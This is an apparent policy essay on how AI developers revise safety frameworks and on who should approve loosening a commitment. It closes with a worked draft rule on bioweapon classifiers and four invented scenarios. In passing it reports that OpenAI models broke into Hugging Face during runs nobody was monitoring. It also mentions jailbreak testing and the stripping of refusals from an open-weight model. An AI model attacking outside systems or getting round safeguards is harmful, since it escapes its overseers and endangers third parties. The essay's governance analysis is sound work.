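OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the result, and outsiders can't tell whether the review took place. In May OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach and announced no changes to it. The company had also promised to review its safeguards if they seemed not to be working, but that promise doesn't cover the framework itself.

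In the most relevant provision, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. This would have been a good review trigger if OpenAI had committed to the update. Instead, it designated Astra as Critical under the old text. When OpenAI announced in August that it needed a broader approach, it cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra, and did not mention any review provision.

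Another provision required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard. The company halted some work on Astra and continued work that met its new security requirements. It could argue that specifying those requirements satisfied the provision. But the framework describes the High standard in detail and has no equivalent for Critical, so outsiders had nothing to compare the requirements with. OpenAI set the standard after it had the model and, 25 days after its first warning, decided that Astra met it. A drafter can avoid this by requiring the company to publish the next level's standard before any model comes close to that level, and to stop development if it hasn't.

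### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

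European rules may explain some of that difference. The EU's Code of Practice, which Google had signed that summer, requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed too, but it addressed manipulation in its separate legal document and did not change the Preparedness Framework.

By mid-2026, Google DeepMind had version 3.1 of its safety framework, which *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* describes as having "Tracked Capability Levels" as well as critical ones. If the tracked levels are lower, as the name suggests, Google DeepMind has added the kind of early threshold that OpenAI removed.

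Many developers wrote their first policies to meet a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next major summit, in Paris the following February. Meta published its first framework a week before the Paris meeting, and Google DeepMind's February revision followed a day later. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape the criteria OpenAI adopted that April, so the deadline also affected a company that already had a policy.

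Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft of its framework ready for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. It missed that May 2025 deadline, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the final framework in August. Unlike the Paris deadline, the one xAI set for itself was not tied to a public event where a missing document would be noticed, and missing it did not delay Grok 4.

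Four more companies later made the Seoul promise, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

### Scoring the frameworks

METR's comparison describes what the policies have in common but doesn't grade them. Most developers say they intend to update their policies as understanding of the risks improves. Such an intention doesn't set a date for the update or specify what evidence would require one.

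In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would accept or specified a capability at which they would pause development, which leaves later reviewers little to check a decision against.

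Those scores measure what companies wrote. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used what sixteen companies had disclosed about their conduct to score them on eight promises made in 2023. The average score was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. A low score may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is especially likely for security.

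High scores can mislead as well. OpenAI came first in that study with 83%, and its models broke into Hugging Face within a year. The researchers had only public evidence, so they could not have scored the runs that OpenAI wasn't monitoring. Studies like these can show what a company hasn't promised or disclosed, but they are much worse at detecting that an existing safeguard is switched off.

### What prompted the changes

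| Change | Main prompt | Scheduled or required in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's revision and Meta's first framework, February 2025 | Probably the Paris summit | Required of Meta; Google DeepMind already had a framework |
| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | Experience, faster releases and other developers' policies | No |
| xAI's final framework, August 2025 | Its own overdue promise | Yes, three months earlier |
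| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | California and EU law | Yes |
| OpenAI's new training safeguards, from July 2026 | The break-in and Astra's test results | No |

It is harder to tell whether an upcoming release influenced the revision. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it published the April 2025 version. But earlier models had scored no higher than medium on persuasion, which the beta allowed for release, and there is no sign that the old text would have held o3 back. The evidence that a release motivated the change is weaker than it was for Anthropic, which changed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

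No developer in the table revised its policy because a routine yearly review had found a failed assumption. Incidents and outside deadlines did more to prompt revisions. The strongest new safeguards were a response to an incident and came only after the models had attacked another company. The documents written to meet deadlines varied widely in quality.

Legal duties have at least improved the provisions for updating. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises only to review the text yearly and "potentially update" it. In the document it wrote for California and the EU, OpenAI lists developments that should prompt a reassessment, including new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. It also adopts SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing the reasons for a material change. When it accepts a model's risks, it will record the foreseeable conditions in which its justification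 might fail, which comes close to listing the assumptions its decision depends on.

OpenAI doesn't promise to publish that list, however, and its schedule for updating model reports has a gap. Every six months it decides whether the report on its most capable model needs an update, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If that release is delayed, the old report stays in place, and the document sets no deadline for the skipped update.

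## Judging whether a revision is justified, and who should decide

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That may be true, but the promise was supposed to hold even when the company no longer wanted to keep it. Anyone judging the revision therefore has to ask what happens to promises in general if companies can drop them for reasons like this.

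### Promises that stop paying

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. A government can announce that it won't pay for flood defences there, but people foresee that once they have built houses, protecting them will be the best policy. So they build, and the government pays for the defences. It gets the result it wanted to avoid, even though it chose sensibly at each step.

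Thomas Schelling had described a private version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then believe the promise, because he could reveal the secret if the victim broke it.

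A developer's promise to pause has the same structure. Suppose that the promise brings the company benefits worth 10 on some scale, because cautious researchers join it and critics relax. There is a 30% chance that the company will have to pause, which would cost it 20 and reduce the danger by an amount it values at 5. In advance, the promise is worth

10 − 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 5.5

so the company should make it. But when the time comes, pausing means a net loss of 15, and the company already has the 10. It will keep its word only if breaking it would cost more than 15 in lost trust, departing staff or legal penalties. If everyone expects it to break the promise, it won't get the 10 either.

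### How a rigid promise distorts judgment

Schelling's victim only has to stay silent to keep the promise, but a developer that promises to pause when a model becomes dangerous also has to judge whether the model is dangerous, and an honest answer may be expensive. Making the promise harder to break doesn't solve this, because a company that can't afford to pause can still decide that the model isn't dangerous.

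Holden Karnofsky saw a promise work well at Anthropic when its goal was within reach. Protecting models against jailbreaks required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he credits the policy with getting them to do it. But he thought people generally understood the policy's next level to require security against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

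Karnofsky concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals. This is good advice for motivating staff, but what a company can achieve may not be enough to make a model safe. A drafter who writes only achievable goals should therefore state separately what safety would require, as Anthropic now does in its recommendations for the industry.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes pressure to find that models had not crossed a threshold. This pressure arose partly because Anthropic made the finding itself. It could have kept a heavy consequence for crossing the threshold and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed it. That would have dealt with the pressure, but not with the impossible security requirement.

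Karnofsky also wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. This is harder to accept, because keeping a time-inconsistent promise looks wrong on its merits when the promise falls due. If observers forgive every change that seems sensible at the time, breaking such a promise carries no penalty and nobody can rely on the next one. People judging a revision on its merits therefore have to consider its effect on later promises.

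In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the policy as a set of hard commitments. He argues that the prospect of public anger was what enforced the policy. He also thinks that a company must face consequences for breaking a promise, even if it had a strong reason to do so.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees about the drawback but calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. The critics' complaint is largely about how Anthropic presented the policy. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the text. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later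 wanted to back out.

Hubinger now replies that he was describing the text and never claimed it wouldn't change, which is a fair account of his words. But someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what the company will do, and they can learn that from the text only if the text is hard to change.

How much people relied on the promise is less clear. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what or who had planned around it. Habryka is a poor example of someone who relied on it, because he had long told Anthropic's staff that their security goals were unachievable. The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version. Thomas admitted that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments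 sound more ironclad than they should have, and that the policy played some role in recruiting.

The critics have shown that the company owed people an explanation and should expect less trust, but not how large the penalty should be, and a badly set penalty could do harm. Mowshowitz prefers an open change made early to a silent breach later, so the early change should bring a smaller penalty. A reader of his post also complained that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. If companies are punished only for breaking promises, they will learn to make fewer of them.

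Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked version 3.0 at first and became more favourable as they studied it. They see three options that Anthropic had:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise and use its escape clause, which would give the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk;
- drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

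They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Their list leaves out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have promised a delay of fixed length, or a pause unless the trust that oversees the company voted to continue. The new policy also keeps the drawback they see in the escape clause. Anthropic still has a reason to argue that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, because that argument can partly justify going ahead. Williams and Freund suggest further promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

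In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, which bears on two predictions. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of what safeguards it had, and promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay is some evidence against his prediction, though six weeks may be too short to count as an extended period. Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. The delay doesn't contradict this, because the policy did not require it.

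### Five questions to ask about a revision

An outsider can use five questions to judge whether a commitment was revised because the reasons for it eroded or because keeping it became inconvenient. The answers don't settle whether the new rule is better, which depends on the evidence about the danger.

**Had the company written down the assumption that failed?** If so, it can't have invented the reason afterwards. Anthropic's old policy mentioned careless rivals in a footnote, but didn't make its promises depend on help from governments. A missing assumption doesn't prove bad faith, because the company may not have foreseen the problem. A dishonest company could also write down an assumption it expects to fail.

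**Would the company make the change if it cost money?** Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can look at what the company did when a change was expensive. OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in the computing cost of the work it monitors, which makes its stated reasons for monitoring more believable. A profitable change may still be right, as when a company saves money by removing a useless classifier.

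**How close is the change to a release, or to a threshold the company would otherwise cross?** Companies that release models every two months will often revise a policy near a release by chance. Karnofsky wanted to change Anthropic's policy well before it applied, because he thought a last-minute change would encourage other companies to abandon their promises. He was probably right, but a company can also avoid suspicion by changing its policy early.

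Outsiders also need to be able to find the change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as Claude Opus 4 came out, reported that the company might have dropped one of its earliest promises. After Anthropic responded, the article added that the company's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it.

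**Does anything replace the lost protection?** Version 3.0 added Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. These give the public more information, but neither stops a release. Chris Painter of METR, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Counting new measures can be misleading because a company may replace one strong protection with several weak ones. The old protection may not need a replacement if the danger it addressed was never real.

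**Does the company ask for as much evidence when it loosens a rule as when it tightens one?** Under its current policy, Anthropic takes on stricter duties only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Yet it dropped the promise to pause because of a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen. But it also adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were needed. There may be too few comparable decisions to reveal a pattern, and a company could use several easy improvements to justify one large retreat.

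The table applies the questions to two of Anthropic's revisions.

| Question | Exempting more insiders from the security standard, May 2025 | Dropping the promise to pause, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption written down? | No | Rivals' conduct, yes; government help, no |
| Made despite a cost? | No sign of it | No, although the new reports take work |
| Close to a release or threshold? | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | No release depended on it, but a research threshold was close |
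| Protection replaced? | Nothing new | With more information, but nothing that stops a release |
| Same evidence for tightening? | Can't tell | No, where the evidence concerns rivals |

The exemption for insiders does worse on most questions, although it was a much smaller change. An outsider with limited time should still examine the larger change more closely, because more depends on it.

### Who approves a change

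The people who know most about a safeguard usually have the most to gain from loosening it. The table compares five possible judges, using the rules in Anthropic's current policy.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness | Role in changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Know the models and the safeguards | Answer for the company's commercial success | Propose changes |
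| Board | Can overrule management | Depends on management for much of its information | Approves changes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stands apart from management | Has less time and technical knowledge | The board consults it |
| Outside reviewers | Can publish their disagreement | May want more work from AI companies | None |
| Regulator | Can compare companies and impose penalties | Works slowly and faces political pressure | None before the change takes effect |

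The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, then inform the board and the trust. But if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the existing risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report. No similar requirement applies to policy changes, even those that remove a safeguard. The trust should have to approve those changes too, since one weakened rule can affect many later reports.

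Anthropic's outside reviewers must understand how tests can mislead and must not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Together, the reviewers see the whole Risk Report, except what the law prevents the company from sharing, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

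The timing of the review is weaker because Anthropic may act before it is finished. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. The reviewers also examine Risk Reports, not changes to the policy. A separate outside review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so the company could pass even if it had adopted a bad rule.

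Karnofsky gives reasons for caution about outside review. Anthropic has almost no experience with it, and impartial reviewers may be hard to find, partly because the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the work. Unfair criticism is also hard to answer in public if the answer depends on secret information. These are good reasons to use more than one reviewer and let the company publish a reply. They don't justify what Williams and Freund describe as the company "grading its own homework" by being the only judge.

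Employees are another check. Anthropic now has to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. It also gives staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, but they can't report a breach of a rule that the company has just removed.

### The auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies promised outside scrutiny in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of protection:

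- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

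The first version had no deadlines, but the administration and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some at a December 3 meeting. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies made a softer promise about the board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

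Under the deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check against. The company could then choose standards it already meets, although an auditor who starts early could also object to weak ones.

The auditors also have a narrower task than judging revisions. They can confirm that a classifier works as the company describes without asking whether the company was right to weaken it. The accord's board committee is better placed to judge that, because it hears from both the auditor and the teams running the controls. The signatories could require the committee's approval for any loosening of a rule, and require the auditor to tell the committee whether the assumption behind the old rule has failed.

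Dividing the work this way gives each judge the task it does best. Executives would propose the change and publish their evidence, and outsiders would check the facts. The trust or an independent committee would then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is partly a question about values, and an auditor has no special authority to answer it.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noted that laws in California and New York require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. But a company that can rewrite its framework can comply by loosening it first. Regulators could close this loophole by penalising companies that loosen a rule without the promised notice or outside review. They would not need to judge every safeguard themselves.

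### Notice before loosening

Kydland and Prescott proposed making economic rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect two years later. The delay would make it hard for legislators to use a new rule to exploit the situation they were in when they passed it.

Two years is far too long for AI, but the idea helps with choosing a notice period. The period should be longer than the usual gap between releases, so that a company can't loosen a rule just to release its next model. If a company releases a model every two months, 90 days is enough. The company could hold the model back until the period ends, but the delay would cost it money.

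Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Its staff had much longer to consider version 3.0. Thomas recalled that many employees could follow early discussion of the idea by January 2025 and had seen drafts close to the final text for at least three months before the release. If the company had published a draft when those employees saw it, the public would have had about 90 days to respond without delaying the change.

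The old rule should stay in force while outsiders review the proposal. The reviewers need a deadline, or they could block a sound change by doing nothing. Anthropic already asks for comments on Risk Reports within 30 days. Using the same deadline here would leave the trust two months of a 90-day notice period to decide.

Some changes can't wait for the full process. For example, a classifier might stop engineers from using a model to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. In such cases, a company could immediately suspend the rule for named users, with the trust's approval, for up to 30 days. A permanent change would still have to go through the full process.

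### The burden of proof and the ratchet

A safety rule should usually be harder to loosen than to tighten, and the reason doesn't depend on distrusting the company. As in the comparison of review clauses and expiry dates, let L be the harm from losing a safeguard that is still needed, and K the harm from keeping one that isn't. If n is the probability that the safeguard is needed, removing it has an expected cost of n × L, and keeping it costs (1 − n) × K. The safeguard is worth having if

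n > K / (K + L)

If L is nine times K, the threshold is 10%. A company should add the safeguard once there is more than a 10% chance that it is needed, and remove it only when at least 90% sure that it isn't needed. These burdens of proof look very different, but they come from the same threshold, so they are consistent with asking a company to treat loosening and tightening alike.

The main objection is that such a rule makes it easy to add safeguards but almost never leads to removing them. The formula allows removal, but the evidence for it may be hard to find. One alarming test can justify a new safeguard, while years without an attack provide little evidence about whether an existing one was needed.

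A reviewer who looks at safeguards one at a time can also miss their combined burden. Suppose that a company has ten safeguards, each with a 15% chance of being needed. Each passes the 10% threshold, although on average only one or two of the ten are needed. If competition for the same staff makes each one twice as burdensome, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%, and none of them passes. The company should then remove some until the burden on the rest falls enough for them to pass.

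A ratchet may also discourage companies from promising much in the first place. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had thought differently about how hard it would be to change. This is one person's retrospective account, but other drafters have the same incentive.

These are good reasons to make justified loosening easier to prove. A company could pay for tests with a safeguard switched off in a closed environment, where a failure wouldn't endanger the public. It could also replace a safeguard without meeting the higher burden if outside testers find the new one at least as strong. When a company adopts a precaution on weak evidence, it could say so at the time and state which test result would be enough to justify removing it. The higher burden would then apply mainly to protections against the worst harms, where L is many times K. For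 a reporting form or a minor procedure, L and K may be nearly equal, and a company should be able to drop the requirement once it is more likely than not to be useless.

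## A worked draft, tested on four scenarios

A one-page commitment can state its purpose, its assumptions and the procedure for changing it. The author wrote the draft below as an illustration. In it, an imaginary developer called Larkfield sells access to its models and promises to run classifiers that detect requests for help with biological weapons. The draft starts from the five assumptions behind Anthropic's similar promise.

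### The draft

1. Duty. Larkfield will run classifiers that block help with biological weapons on every route to any model that it trained with more than 10^25 operations or that scores 22% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test. It will test every model before release.
2. Purpose. To keep Larkfield's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon.
3. Assumptions. (a) Without classifiers, these models would significantly help novices or trained biologists. (b) Outside testers can't find a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. (c) Nobody can download an unguarded model that helps as much.
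4. Review. An outside reviewer, whom the independent directors choose, checks the assumptions every 90 days. A review also starts within three days if evidence contradicts an assumption, a model below the compute figure scores 22%, a downloadable model comes within five points of Larkfield's best score, or a measurement is missing. The reviewer publishes its findings within 30 days.
5. During a review. The classifiers stay on.
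6. Tightening. The safety officer or the reviewer can order stricter measures at once.
7. Loosening. If the reviewer finds that (a) or (c) has failed for a model, the independent directors can exempt that model after 90 days' public notice. For (a), laboratory trials with novices and with trained biologists must both put the benefit below 1.5 times, at the top of a 95% interval. Cost is not a reason. Larkfield can replace a classifier once the reviewer finds the new one as strong.
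8. Missed review. While a review is overdue, Larkfield releases no model more capable than its current ones.

### Reasons for the wording

The duty depends on a test score as well as compute, because compute alone would miss a small model with the same knowledge as a large one. The test covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Larkfield tied the score to expert performance rather than to the best current model, because a bar tied to the best model would, like a relative compute threshold, rise past older models that were still dangerous. That bar would also start much higher, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for that OpenAI model. The compute figure is a backstop in case testers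 fail to get a large model's best performance. The words "every route" rule out a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The purpose covers "anyone" because a promise limited to novices would leave out trained scientists. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), all five biological cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report involved scientists. The company blocked the scientists, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

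A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. The 1,700 hours come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports that testers spent that long on the company's newer system without finding a universal jailbreak. Ten people could do that much work in about a month. If the draft treated any successful attack as a failure of the assumption, Larkfield would be reviewing its classifiers constantly, since Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

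The draft specifies laboratory trials because a company free to choose the kind of trial could pick one likely to give the answer it wanted. Two studies published in February 2026 show how results can differ between kinds of trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

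That laboratory result would not be enough to loosen Larkfield's rule. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The draft's limit of 1.5 for the top of that interval is a judgment, and meeting it could take a very large trial. If 6.6% of people complete a task without AI and the model gives no help, a trial needs at least 660 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 1.5. For an easier step that 55% complete, about 40 in each group could be enough. The reviewer should choose which steps to measure, because a company might choose the ones where AI helps least.

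Checking every 90 days is frequent enough to notice most rivals catching up, while checking yearly is not. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long each major downloadable model took to match a closed model's general score: 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. The lag depends on the subject. For cyber abilities, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six or seven months, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it had narrowed since 2025. None of these figures measures biology, so the draft compares scores on a biological test instead of assuming a lag.

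An outside reviewer replaces Larkfield's safety team because the team would be judging its own work. The 30-day deadline is realistic for checking a model. SecureBio (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release with only a week of access, from April 2 to 9, 2026. Without a deadline, the reviewer could leave a doubtful assumption open for months.

The remaining clauses determine who bears the risk of delay. The classifiers stay on during a review because that is safer than suspending them. If a review is late, new releases stop, which puts more pressure on the company than letting the rule expire would. Changes that tighten the rule skip the 90-day notice period because the warning would help attackers. The draft also omits a limit on cost by design, and a drafter who wanted one would have to add it in advance.

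### Four scenarios

Each scenario is invented and starts from the original draft, in force from January 4, 2027.

| What happens | Clauses | Who decides | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model reaches the test score | 1, 4 and 6 | Nobody has to for the classifiers; the safety officer for the compute figure | 0 for the classifiers, 33 for the figure | Classifiers on at release; lower compute figure |
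| A trial finds little help to novices | 4 and 7 | The reviewer, then the independent directors | 33 for the first answer, 242 in all | Classifiers come off the tested model only |
| A rival releases an equal, unguarded model | 4 and 7 | The independent directors | 33 | No change |
| Classifiers become costly before a launch | 7 | Nobody has the power to grant an exemption | 0 | Costly classifiers stay until a cheaper one passes, 70 days later |

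**The small model.** On March 1, 2027, Larkfield finishes a model that took 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the compute figure. It scores 41% on the virology test. The duty already covers it, so Larkfield can sell it only with classifiers. The result also starts a review of the compute figure. By April 3 the reviewer reports that 10^25 is too high to be a backstop, and the safety officer lowers it to 3 × 10^24. Under a rule based only on compute, Larkfield could have sold the model without classifiers. At Tadepalli's rate of algorithmic progress, 2.5 times a year, developers could cut the compute needed from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 operations in about 16 months.

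**The reassuring trial.** On June 7, 2027, researchers publish a trial in which 400 novices worked in a laboratory, half of them with an unguarded copy of Larkfield 3, a 2026 model. Those with the model did 1.1 times as well as those without it, and the uncertainty interval reaches up to 1.3. The reviewer confirms the result by July 10, but the directors can't exempt the model yet because nobody has tested trained biologists.

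This requirement would probably satisfy some of the people most worried about AI and biology. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience is weak protection. A model that does little for a beginner may still help someone who already has those skills.

A second trial, published on October 4, finds that trained biologists also gain little, with an upper limit of 1.4. The reviewer confirms the result by November 6, and the directors give notice that day. Larkfield removes the classifiers from Larkfield 3 on February 4, 2028, but keeps them on its newer models. Eight months is slow, and few customers may still use the old model by then. The draft allows the delay because removing the classifiers wrongly would be worse than removing them late.

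**The unguarded rival.** Larkfield 4 goes on sale on February 1, 2027. On May 7, 95 days later, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores one point lower on the virology test. The rival's model refuses dangerous requests, but the reviewer removes the refusals in two days. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that open-weight models are easier to manipulate. On June 9 the reviewer reports that the model is effectively unguarded and helps as much as Larkfield 4 on every biological test.

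Assumption (c) has failed for Larkfield 4, so the directors may exempt it starting September 7, but they decide not to. Larkfield 5 is due in August, the rival doesn't match it, and the company will have to run classifiers on it anyway. Taking them off the older model would save very little, and the reviewer might have missed an ability that only Larkfield 4 has. If the classifiers had been expensive, the directors would have had a better case for the exemption.

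**The expensive classifiers.** On September 8, 2027, twelve days before a launch, engineers find that their cheap classifier doesn't work on the new model because the probe it uses to read the model's internal activity needs retraining. The older kind of classifier still works but costs much more. Anthropic says its first version added 23.7% to computing costs and its newer one adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one also refuses fewer harmless requests, 0.05% compared with 0.38%.

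Larkfield's chief executive asks the directors for a six-week exemption. They have no power to grant one, because every assumption still holds and cost is not a valid reason for an exemption. The company could wait, but it chooses to launch with the expensive classifier. Engineers finish retraining the probe on October 18, and the reviewer confirms on November 17 that the cheap classifier is as strong as the expensive one. If the model uses $10 million of computing a month, using the expensive classifier for the 58 days since the launch has cost about $4.5 million extra, which gives Larkfield a good reason to start retraining earlier next time.

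### Two ways the draft can fail

A review starts if a measurement is missing, but the draft has no rule for an outdated one. The reviewer could keep citing the 2027 trials while Larkfield released better models. The classifiers would stay on those models, but everyone might miss that the models now helped with steps the classifiers didn't cover.

The 2025 laboratory trial shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 ended up using the right ones with the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many of the failures, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

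The problem would show up as a series of quarterly reports that cite the same trial even though the models have changed. Larkfield could fix this by adding a rule that a result lapses and counts as missing when Larkfield releases a more capable model. It couldn't run a new laboratory trial each time, since Hong and colleagues published theirs 237 days after the first session. But within days, the reviewer could give the new model the questions that the earlier participants couldn't answer. If the new model answers them correctly, the old trial is no longer good evidence about it, and Larkfield should pay for another.

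The reviewer could also come to depend on Larkfield. The directors choose the reviewer, but Larkfield pays the fees and controls access to the models, so a reviewer that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's rule against reviewers that depend entirely on AI companies could still allow one that earns 90% of its income from them.

Reviewers who depend on a developer for access sometimes still publish criticism. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological filters off. After the model's limited release, SecureBio published a test in which the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. But a developer can withdraw that kind of access, and outsiders wouldn't see the criticisms that a more cautious reviewer left out.

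Warning signs would include two years of reports without a serious disagreement, or findings that soften after Larkfield has read the draft. Larkfield could cap the share of the reviewer's income that comes from AI developers and give the reviewer a three-year contract that Larkfield can't end early. A low cap might rule out every qualified reviewer because, as Anthropic notes, there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review.

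A second reviewer would therefore help. After each quarterly review, a lottery with a one-in-four chance would decide whether the second reviewer repeats the work, and Larkfield would publish both reports. The chance of at least one repeat would be 68% in one year and 90% in two. If the second reviewer keeps finding problems that the regular reviewer missed, the directors should replace the regular reviewer.
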